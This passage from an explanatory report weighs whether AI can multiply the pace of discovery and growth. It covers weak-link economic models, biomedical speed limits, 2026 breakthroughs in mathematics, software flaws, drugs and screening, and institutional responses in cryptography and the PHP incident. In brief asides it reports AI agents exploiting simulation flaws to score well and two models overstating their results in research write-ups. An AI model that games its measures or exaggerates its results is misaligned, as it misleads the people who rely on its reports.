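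They then used the model to project future growth. In it, automation speeds up research as well as production, and research leads to further automation. In the slow version, machines keep improving at the rate American business has seen since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than on the old trend. For the first 75 years it makes almost no difference whether machines can ever do the last 3 per cent of tasks.

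In the fast version, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Around 2060 income becomes infinite, a mathematical sign of explosive growth, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones's talk in May gave somewhat higher figures, including 13 per cent for 2040. Even 13 per cent is only six or seven times the historical rate, and fitting a century of growth into a decade would take ten times that rate.

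Critics say the model assumes slow automation. Firms start by automating about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year in the slow version and 4 per cent in the fast one. At a steady 4 per cent, people would still be doing half of those tasks after 17 years.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts that robots will do general labour about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. If so, the remaining weak links would be things like energy rather than human labour. The blog also notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) adds that companies have strong reasons to aim inventions at bottlenecks, whereas Jones and Tonetti's model spreads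 innovation across all tasks. The model also leaves out self-improving AI and digital workers.

Two precedents support Jones. Self-driving cars completed a desert race in 2005, but more than 20 years later people still do most of the driving. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more radiologists, with higher pay, because they do more than read scans. Both examples involve AI built for one job, so they are weaker evidence about systems that can learn most jobs. Jones and Tonetti describe their two versions as extremes, but growth could be faster than in either if general-purpose robots arrive soon.

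*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how quickly AI will progress.

### A ten-year medical project

Research also has slow steps that limit its overall pace. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) compiles 20 measurements from 16 publications of how much AI had sped up research tasks. Most of the speedups were either less than threefold or far larger. One system wrote encyclopaedia-style articles in 8 minutes that take human editors 10 to 40 hours, and an automated chemistry laboratory ran 688 experiments in 8 days, about 40 times as fast as people would have.

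Hebenstreit and colleagues estimated that current AI could double the speed of both mental and laboratory work. For much more advanced AI they assumed a 100-fold speed-up in mental work and a 25-fold speed-up in laboratory work, which gives:

total time = thinking time ÷ 100 + laboratory time ÷ 25 + waiting time

Waiting time covers processes that nobody can hurry, such as cells growing or a tumour developing. A three-year project with 24 months of thinking, 9 months of laboratory work and 3 months of waiting would shrink to 3.6 months, a tenfold acceleration.

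A project with more waiting gains less. Suppose one takes ten years, with three years of thinking, five at the laboratory bench and two of unavoidable waiting:

3 ÷ 100 + 5 ÷ 25 + 2 = 0.03 + 0.2 + 2 = about 2.2 years

The project would finish about 4.5 times as fast, and waiting would take up 90 per cent of the shortened schedule. If AI sped up only the thinking, the project would still take seven years. Even if thinking and laboratory work were instant, two years of waiting would remain, so the project could never finish more than five times as fast. This calculation uses the weak-link formula with σ at 0.5 and shares of time in place of shares of cost. A new drug would then need human trials, which usually take eight to ten years.

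Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers to apply the estimated speed-ups to projects they had led, which had lasted six years on average. Seven of the eight thought the speed-ups were too high for running experiments and for generating hypotheses, and all seven who answered thought the same for designing experiments. The researchers found large gains more plausible for ethics approval, writing and publication. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit on the acceleration.

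Eight people are a small sample, and they may have been judging future AI by the tools they knew. But their doubts that AI could shorten the waiting are hard to answer. As one pointed out, a study of a treatment's effect after three months has to last at least three months.

Some delays come from institutions rather than biology. Ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers typically spend about six hours on a paper in each round. Journals and universities could remove much of this delay without new technology.

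### Getting more from scarce experiments

Even if each project has to wait two years for results, AI could manage thousands of projects at once, and after two years their results would start to arrive in large numbers. The wait slows the overall pace only when each project builds on the results of the last, or when projects compete for the same laboratories, materials or patients.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that as the cost of producing hypotheses approaches zero, the bottleneck will move to laboratory experiments. Clinical trials need volunteers, and more personalised medicines would divide patients into smaller groups, making it harder to recruit enough for each trial. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug has roughly doubled every nine years, despite advances in computer-aided design.

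Even if experiments stay slow, abundant AI reasoning could make each one more useful. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that AI could rank ideas before anyone tests them, search old data for reasons to reject some, and use simulations to filter out others. About 7 of every 100 drugs that enter trials win approval. If better selection raised that to 14, the same number of trials would produce twice as many approved drugs, without shortening any trial. Perfect selection would produce about 14 times as many as now.

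AI is unlikely to get near that limit soon. Patient records show which things occur together, but often not which causes which. Simulations are approximations, and AI agents are good at exploiting the flaws in them to get a high score without solving the real problem. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend using simulations as filters, not as substitutes for experiments.

Robots could ease the shortage of laboratory work by running experiments day and night. In the ten-year example, faster bench work cuts the time from seven years to 2.2. Bayesian Investor thinks fairly ordinary hardware engineering is now the main constraint on robots. Tomašev and colleagues expect laboratories to need custom-made robots on a large scale. Robots also cannot make cells divide faster than biology allows.

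MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a third reply, that overall progress is an average across fields. If two fields each account for half of spending, and one speeds up tenfold while the other does not change, overall progress is at first 5.5 times as fast. But if σ is below 1, the fast field's share of spending shrinks, as farming's and computing's did, and the average falls back towards the slow field's rate.

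That drift matters for living standards but much less for adaptation, because a regulator responsible for the fast field would face a tenfold increase whatever happened in the other field.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the delay to come after discovery. They regard AI as a "normal technology" that will take a long time to change society, as electricity did. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, they would count a better language model as an invention, a legal research tool that uses it as an innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool as diffusion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan adds that there is a big gap between models and products, and that testing a model does not show whether products based on it are useful.

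People have taken up chatbots faster than this might suggest, though they still use them for only a small share of their working hours. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor expressed surprise that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had won them new supporters, and they do not think one model should change anyone's mind.

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on growth if it spread slowly. He multiplied the share of tasks that firms would find it profitable to hand to AI within ten years by the savings on those tasks, and concluded that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (TFP) growth. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year.

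An extra 0.7 percentage points a year would roughly double the American TFP growth rate of 1970–2014 but leave it below the rate of 1920–1970. Both estimates measure savings on existing work, so they leave out faster discovery, which the argument for a century of progress in a decade depends on.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI could slow science down. In AI Snake Oil they compare efforts to speed up paper-writing to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. Scientists can read only so many papers, so when a field publishes more, they tend to fall back on work that is already well known, and new ideas are less likely to be noticed.

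AI can also produce errors faster than reviewers catch them. Narayanan and Kapoor found that mistakes in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. Other researchers reviewed over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI and found no clinically useful tool. Accurate predictions can even lead people to keep believing a wrong theory. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' movements well by adding more and more small circles to the planets' orbits.

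A reader commented on a repost of the essay that it describes AI similar to the language models of July 2025, while the heads of AI companies forecast something very different. That is a fair answer to the point about errors, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could help to find them. It is a weaker answer to the point about attention, because more capable AI would write more papers for the same number of human readers. Science would then speed up only if scientists also trusted AI to do much of the reading.

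### Why harms may come before benefits

Jones argues that the weak links delaying AI's benefits may bring its dangers forward. Large benefits require people to strengthen nearly every link in the chain, but breaking one can be enough to cause serious harm. In his example, a criminal could use AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before the same AI had made most people much richer.

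The production function shows how large the difference can be. If something reduces a task with cost share s to a fraction x of its usual amount, then:

output after ÷ output before = (1 − s + s × x^((σ−1)/σ))^(−σ/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.3, unlimited free software would raise American output by less than 1 per cent. An attack that left only a tenth of the country's software working would cut output by about half. With σ at 0.5, the gain would be 2 per cent and the loss about 15 per cent. These figures assume that nobody works around the damage, so they describe the first days after an attack better than the following year.

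Jones also suggests that nuclear weapons have been manageable because so few people have them. He worries about what would happen if AI let anyone design a virus that was deadlier than Ebola and spread for three months before causing symptoms. He thinks it would be easy to justify spending a third of 1 per cent of American GDP, about $100 billion, on AI safety.

But weak links hold back attackers too. Someone with an AI's design for a biological weapon still has to obtain materials, grow the organism and spread it. Jones's argument is therefore strongest for attacks that happen entirely on computers. It would become stronger for biology if cheap robotic laboratories became common, but those laboratories would also remove one of the main limits on medical research.

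## What AI has done for science so far

Mathematical research needs no laboratories or volunteers, so any acceleration from AI should appear there first. It did in 2026, on an unprecedented scale. In sciences that depend on experiments, the effects so far are smaller and harder to measure.

### Mathematics in 2026

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with more such pairs than he had conjectured. Within a week, people had adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

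In September an internal OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have smooth solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million reward, and only one of the others had been solved before. Mint reports that in 2000 the mathematician Alain Connes called these problems "totally inaccessible to computers".

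On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 more open problems, and soon withdrew three of the papers. The Navier–Stokes result had needed a swarm of AI agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing. *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* (The Indian Express) reports that nearly every October result came from one agent answering one prompt, with about three hours of computing. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate in *On mass-produced math* that each result cost $100 to $1,000.

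That price doesn't include failed attempts. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, each result would cost between about $1,000 and $11,000, or up to about a month of a mathematician's salary.

Leech and colleagues report full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases for another 27 per cent. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which are often easier to find than general proofs. On the day of release, 127 results had proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Four days later, about 156 had Lean proofs, or 42 per cent.

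One October paper made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. According to the hypothesis, all the points still in question lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. Mathematicians had been able to rule out such points only in a thin, narrowing sliver at the strip's edges, and the October paper ruled them out in a quarter of the strip.

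On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Singal (2026) reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof* that on 21 November the two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of proofs declared "full confidence" in the proof.

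No person could read a proof of that length. Alpöge's colleagues, again working with Claude, cut it to 76,000 lines in five days, according to *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* on the Czech site Root.cz. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, then explained the central argument in 15 steps.

### Counting solved problems

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, measured the wave by ranking open problems according to how often papers mention them, then counting how many of the top 100 mathematicians or AI had resolved, and when. The answer was 32 in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. At an annual rate, the recent pace is 16 times that record and about 70 times the average since 1992.

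This method kept companies from picking an easy list, because mathematicians had chosen which problems to discuss long before AI could solve any of them. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is evidence against the suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples.

But a problem can be famous without being useful. Mathematicians discuss some questions because they are old and easy to state, and others because many theorems depend on the answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sorts its own collection of open problems into tiers of significance with the help of mathematicians (*About FrontierMath*, 2026).

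The list is also finite, with at most 68 of its 100 problems left. At the current pace these would be solved in about a year, and the number of new solutions would then fall to zero however good AI had become. New problems might not replace them at the same rate. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* points out that mathematicians have usually found new conjectures while struggling with old ones. If AI removes that struggle, new questions may also come more slowly.

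Other counts are less reliable. A website called Left to Solve reported 2,616 solutions over a few days in late November, after its teenage founder invited people to use their AI subscriptions to solve problems. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* found that many of the problems came from an encyclopaedia of number sequences. Some solutions were correct proofs of the wrong statement, because somebody had mistranslated the question into Lean. Leech and colleagues mention that the October papers solved 90 of the "top 500" open problems, but ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having language models compare them in pairs.

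Even the older baselines are uncertain. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of Erdős's problems changed from "open" to "solved" on the main list between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Some of the solutions were years old but newly noticed.

The acceleration in mathematics is still very large, but these points limit what it means for everyone else. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he had no doubt that some would follow once people understood the ideas.

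New mathematics can take years to reach practical use, as it did in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). In the mid-2000s, mathematicians and engineers worked out how to reconstruct an image from far fewer measurements than previously thought necessary. As CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* explains, their method, compressed sensing, let patients spend much less time in the scanner. American regulators cleared the first commercial scanners to use it in 2017, about a decade later. Cryptography is the most likely exception to such delays because it is mathematics already in daily use, and in November Anthropic published results found by AI on the lattice methods meant to protect data from quantum computers.

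### Algorithms and software flaws

Better algorithms and safer software are closer to practical use than theorems are, and computers can still check most of the results. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) used public records in both areas to look for a change of pace around January 2026.

The discovery of software security flaws sped up sharply in 2026. Developers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 flaws in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. For OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, the count rose from 6 to 39 by early August, and AI had found at least 18 of those. Microsoft was reporting flaws at about two and a half times its 2025 rate.

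Many of the new flaws were minor. Of the 15 cURL flaws that METR linked to AI, 12 had the lowest severity rating. In the first half of 2026, the number of reported flaws rose by 45 per cent on the previous six months, but the number known to have been used in attacks rose by 10 per cent. Attacks often come months or years after a flaw is published, so the gap may close.

Progress on algorithms did not speed up in the same way. METR followed seven long-running measures, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish, the speed of commercial planning software and the time needed to train a small language model, and found no clear acceleration in any of them. Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, and almost none of its improvements were credited to AI. METR was puzzled not to see a clearer speed-up, since AI companies had announced many improvements to their own algorithms.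 Its possible explanations include secrecy and the much larger sums spent on finding security flaws.

One of the seven measures has since improved sharply. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps, and theorists have spent decades trying to lower the exponent, which cannot go below 2. The six improvements after 2010 lowered the record by only 0.0024, to about 2.3713. One of the October papers lowered it to 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large as those six combined. But nobody has found a case where the new method is faster on a real computer, according to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The exponent describes how the number of steps grows as the grids become enormous, and the grids people multiply in practice are too small to benefit.

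### Predicting proteins and storms

AI's best-established contributions to the natural sciences are predictions. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. Biologists used to need months or years of laboratory work to find one shape, and over half a century they recorded about 200,000. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the order of the molecules in the chain. In a blind test in 2020, its typical error was just under one ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with almost three for the next-best method.

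*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) notes that the public AlphaFold database now has predictions for more than 200 million proteins. This thousandfold increase in available structures did not produce a comparable increase in medicines. Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists design a molecule that fits it, but they cannot learn from the shape whether changing the protein will cure anyone. King also distinguishes prediction from science done independently. People chose AlphaFold's question, training data and measure of success.

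An accurate hurricane forecast is useful by itself, unlike a protein's shape. Google DeepMind described its hurricane model in *Nature* in August 2026. The model forecasts a storm three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead, AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). That gives coastal towns roughly an extra day to prepare. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks DeepMind's among its best tools.

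The meteorologist Michael Lowry compared the model with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September, in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. The model's five-day forecasts of storms' paths were up to 30 per cent more accurate than the official ones, and it matched the official forecasts on strength. One partial season has few storms, so the exact margin could easily change.

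AI reached practical use quickly in weather forecasting because little else had to change. The center already had satellites, forecasters and a public warning system, and it could check every new forecast against the weather within days, whereas a medical prediction can take years to check.

### Drugs and breast screening

Companies have used AI to choose which protein a drug should act on and to design the molecule. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 21 of the 24 such drugs that had completed phase I had passed (88 per cent), as had 4 of the 10 that had completed phase II (40 per cent). The pass rates for all drugs are 47 per cent in phase I and 28 per cent in phase II.

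If those rates held and the later stages did not change, about 18 of every 100 AI-designed drugs that entered trials would reach patients, compared with 7 today. The phase I result is encouraging and suggests that AI is good at designing molecules the body tolerates. The phase II sample of ten drugs is far too small to show an improvement, because four passes would not be unusual even if AI had made no difference.

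Results for individual drugs are mixed. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. In a phase II trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. But each group had only about 18 people. Recursion, another company that relies on AI, dropped its lead drug in 2025 after early signs of benefit faded.

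The most advanced drug candidate designed with AI is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill whose designers combined machine learning with simulations of how molecules bind. In December 2025 its owner, Takeda, reported success in two phase III trials. At that point no regulator had approved a drug that AI had designed from scratch. Trials and approval take 10.5 years on average, so most drugs that chemists design with the AI of 2026 could not reach pharmacies before the mid-2030s unless trials become shorter.

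The evidence for AI is better in breast screening. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, software rated the risk of cancer in each X-ray image. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the software marking suspicious areas. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every image without AI.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for ordinary screening, without more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group. That difference could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that the software was missing dangerous tumours. Interim results had shown that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

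The trial began in 2021, and its full results appeared in January 2026. The software already existed, but the researchers needed almost five years because they had to wait to see which women developed cancer after a clear scan. It will take longer to establish whether the extra detections save lives. By the time a trial like this ends, hospitals can buy much newer software than the version it tested.

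### What scientists do with the time they save

Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States. Nearly half used AI every day. On average the scientists thought it saved them almost seven hours a week, though people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. Google, which sells AI, carried out the study with MIT researchers.

About 41 per cent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. This is direct evidence of weak links in ordinary research, where laboratories cannot test ideas as fast as AI supplies them.

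Bottlenecks also limit how much AI speeds up mathematics. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) reports being about 50 per cent more productive with AI, although it can often do in minutes what used to take hours. Choosing a theorem worth proving and presenting the proof clearly still take time.

Scientists are writing more papers, though paper counts are weak evidence of discovery. The number of papers in the natural sciences that involve AI grew by more than a quarter between 2024 and 2025, to about 80,000, according to a Stanford report cited in *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026). METR found that mathematicians posted 377 new papers on combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangements, to the main preprint site in January 2026, and 743 in July.

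A study published in *Nature* in January, and described in Mint, analysed 41.3 million natural science papers. Researchers who used AI published more and received more citations. But AI use was also associated with an almost 5 per cent narrower range of topics and 22 per cent less engagement between scientists working on related questions. One likely reason is that AI works best where data are plentiful, so researchers work on the same well-documented problems.

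AI may not be responsible for all of the personal benefits, because ambitious scientists are probably quicker to take up new tools. The narrowing is small, and many of the papers date from long before chatbots. However, Google's survey suggests that current tools have a similar effect. Almost half of the scientists said AI pushed them towards safer projects that were sure to produce a publishable result, and only 28 per cent said it helped them take on more speculative ones. If breakthroughs come mainly from risky work, AI could raise the number of findings while making breakthroughs a smaller share of them.

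### AI working alone

Machines have run their own experiments for years within narrow limits. King led the team that built Adam, a robot that studied the genes of baker's yeast. It kept a list of competing hypotheses, chose the experiment that would best distinguish them, carried it out and updated the probability of each hypothesis. In 2009 the team reported that Adam had made new discoveries this way. But Adam could study only yeast genes, and people had written its background knowledge into it.

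Newer tests assess whether general-purpose AI can handle research that nobody has broken into steps. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) describes one. People had recently invented a better method of training AI models, and Epoch AI asked two models that had not seen it to find something as good. Each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

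Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they had already learned the human method. That prior knowledge makes their scores a poor guide to originality.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on two questions from then-unpublished research, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions make a very small test, and agents have improved since July, but the pattern matches Epoch AI's finding. The models could build and run experiments well, and were much weaker at deciding which experiments were worth running and what the results meant.

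These scores look odd beside a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The difference is probably mostly due to how easily people can check the answers. The proof checker Lean rejects a wrong proof at once, while a training experiment costs money and gives a noisy result. An AI's exaggerations therefore do no harm when Lean checks its proofs, but they mislead people about its experiments.

The models in these tests were also less capable than the unreleased models that produced the autumn's mathematical results, so part of the difference may disappear when Epoch AI or others repeat the tests with more capable models.

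### Has the pace of discovery multiplied?

The rate of discovery has risen by a factor of at least 16 in mathematics, measured by famous problems solved, and by a factor of roughly two to seven in software security, depending on the program. These gains came within a single year. METR recalls that as late as April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why language models that had memorised nearly every known fact had not made one new discovery.

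In the rest of science, the best available figure is the seven hours a week that scientists say AI saves them. Someone who works 45 hours a week could do about 18 per cent more with that time. If every researcher did so, the idea production function with λ at 0.75 implies that technology would grow about 14 per cent faster. American TFP has grown by 0.64 per cent a year since 1970, so this would add about 0.09 percentage points a year, and only after the new ideas had come into use.

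Nobody could find an effect of that size in the official figures for output per hour, because statisticians sometimes revise those figures by several times as much. So the absence of a visible productivity boost is weak evidence against an effect from AI. It is consistent with a modest acceleration in most of science, or with a much larger one whose results still need factories and trials. It does rule out that AI is already transforming the whole economy.

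The second premise, that AI can multiply the pace of discovery, therefore already holds for work that a computer can check. For drugs, materials and most of biology it remains a forecast, and the growing backlogs suggest that the first large gains there would come as much from more laboratory capacity as from better ideas. Even discoveries that a computer can check can be hard to adapt to. A new theorem rarely requires anyone to act, but every security flaw that AI finds needs a repair, which someone has to install on every affected machine before attackers find the flaw with similar AI.

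## Whether institutions are keeping up in 2026

People do not install security fixes faster just because AI finds flaws faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse base much of their worry in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* on this asymmetry. They argue that speeding up technology but not people has the same effect as slowing people down. A tenfold acceleration would be like living through a century of ordinary technological change while awake for only 1 hour 40 minutes a day, a tenth of a normal waking day.

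They apply the same factor to the Cuban missile crisis, which shortens its 13 days in October 1962 to 31 hours. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum, and Vasily Arkhipov would have had less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if he and the others had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a very different and much riskier course.

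His remark is good evidence that haste makes decisions worse, but whether faster invention would cause such haste is less clear. The crisis lasted 13 days because ships took days to reach Cuba, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours, and both leaders wanted time to think. If people invented things ten times as fast, they might face more crises per decade without having to settle each one in a tenth of the time. Some inventions shorten the time available for a decision, as missiles did when they replaced bombers, but many do not.

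Institutions can also hurry, as drug regulators did in 2020. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers might help a great deal, but they expect human brains and fixed institutional schedules to remain a limit. So an institution's speed in responding to one event matters, but less than its ability to handle many at once and finish the slow work that follows. Events in cryptography, software security, mathematics and law in 2026 provide some evidence on both.

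### Cryptography: a verdict in a day, a replacement in a decade

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted replacements based on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Of these, ML-KEM sets up shared keys for encrypted messages, and ML-DSA creates digital signatures.

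In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had helped develop better attacks on HAWK, an experimental signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of a standard cipher, AES. HAWK's developers withdrew it from NIST's selection process the next day, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. Claude spent about a week on the AES attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

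An internal Claude model later found a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It beats every earlier method once the problems are large enough, but at the sizes people use, it needs far more computing power than the best older attacks, which are themselves impractical. Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption* reports that Anthropic showed the work privately to several cryptographers on 16 November. Anthropic published it on 30 November. The same day, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 independent cryptographers, concluded that the standards were safe for now and that the move to them should continue. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in them.

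The technical response was about as fast as it could have been, and the two weeks' notice made that possible. Anthropic handled public communication less well. One of its engineers shared the panel's website the day before publication, and people guessed that the company had broken something important. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asking why it was up to "random folks like me" to reassure people about cryptocurrencies.

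The two companies reported another, more serious discovery in a joint statement that OpenAI published on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* quotes Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery new and valid and also saw no immediate danger.

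The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their research into weaknesses in cryptography and to leave any further work to small teams that coordinated closely with the agency. The companies announced no suspension, and the news agency AFP took their statement to mean that the research was continuing, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses.

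Replacing the encryption takes much longer because many programs and devices come with their own copy of the old cryptography, and someone has to update each one. A White House memo of June 2026 told federal agencies to adopt the new way of setting up keys in their most important systems by the end of 2030, the new signatures by the end of 2031, and both in most other systems by 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Meanwhile, adversaries can steal encrypted data and store it until they can read it, so delay may already be causing some harm where information must stay secret for decades.

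On 2 December US officials called for a faster move. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to finish their own moves in the first half of 2027, more than three years before the first federal deadline. They have fewer old machines than a government and a strong interest in looking careful. But they also know what the weaknesses are, so their choice of date is the best public evidence that 2030 may be too late. Only a small group of people can check this, because the details are secret.

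### PHP: repaired in ten weeks, and mostly not installed

About 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that let a stranger take control of a web server. The first occurred when PHP ran out of memory while setting up the data for a visitor's request and its clean-up code then treated the half-finished data as valid, according to PHP's *News Archive* (2026).

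In 2024 a PHP developer working through the results of a security audit noticed signs of the memory problem. Nobody knew how an attacker might use it, each possible fix had drawbacks, and the team never agreed on one, according to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology site. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security company Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently identified the same cause that day. Calif's researchers had used an AI model, though a person chose where to look. The maintainers then made the repair their top priority and had it ready in 71 days.

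The release was planned for 22 October, but word got out on the 20th. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* gives the sequence. The flaws' reference numbers appeared on internet forums that afternoon, and the maintainers moved the release forward by a day. Half an hour later, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. The next morning, a software supplier issued fixed versions more than six hours early, which gave attackers a chance to study the fix before most people could install it.

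Amazon's decoy servers had already recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, and nobody has explained how that attacker knew about them. The internet company Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the release, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and millions soon after, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. London's Metropolitan Police and several Dutch government services took websites offline as a precaution. Australia's cyber security agency took down the site that carried its own advice on the flaws.

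Administrators rushed to update PHP for two days and then largely stopped. They updated about 4.3 million services on each of 22 and 23 October, but after nearly a week only a quarter of the services that reveal their version had the fix, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). That left 32.5 million apparently without it, though this count is too high because some suppliers fix old versions without changing the version number. Even so, on 19 November, when the maintainers were about to release another round of critical fixes, more than half of the exposed servers still lacked the October fixes, according to Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026).

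Yet the mass break-ins that people feared did not happen. Three weeks after the release, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* described millions of attempts and only a handful of confirmed break-ins. In one serious campaign, attackers whom the security company Dream linked to China chose 240 vulnerable firewalls in four countries, took over 24, and then stole login credentials from a network affiliated with the US government, according to Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network*.

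Even these well-prepared attackers had a success rate of only about one in ten, because an attacker has to know how one particular build of PHP arranges its memory. That explains much of the good outcome. Most owners of unrepaired servers were safe because the attack was difficult, not because they had responded. If an equally widespread flaw had been easy to exploit, tens of millions of servers would have been open to attack a week after the repair came out.

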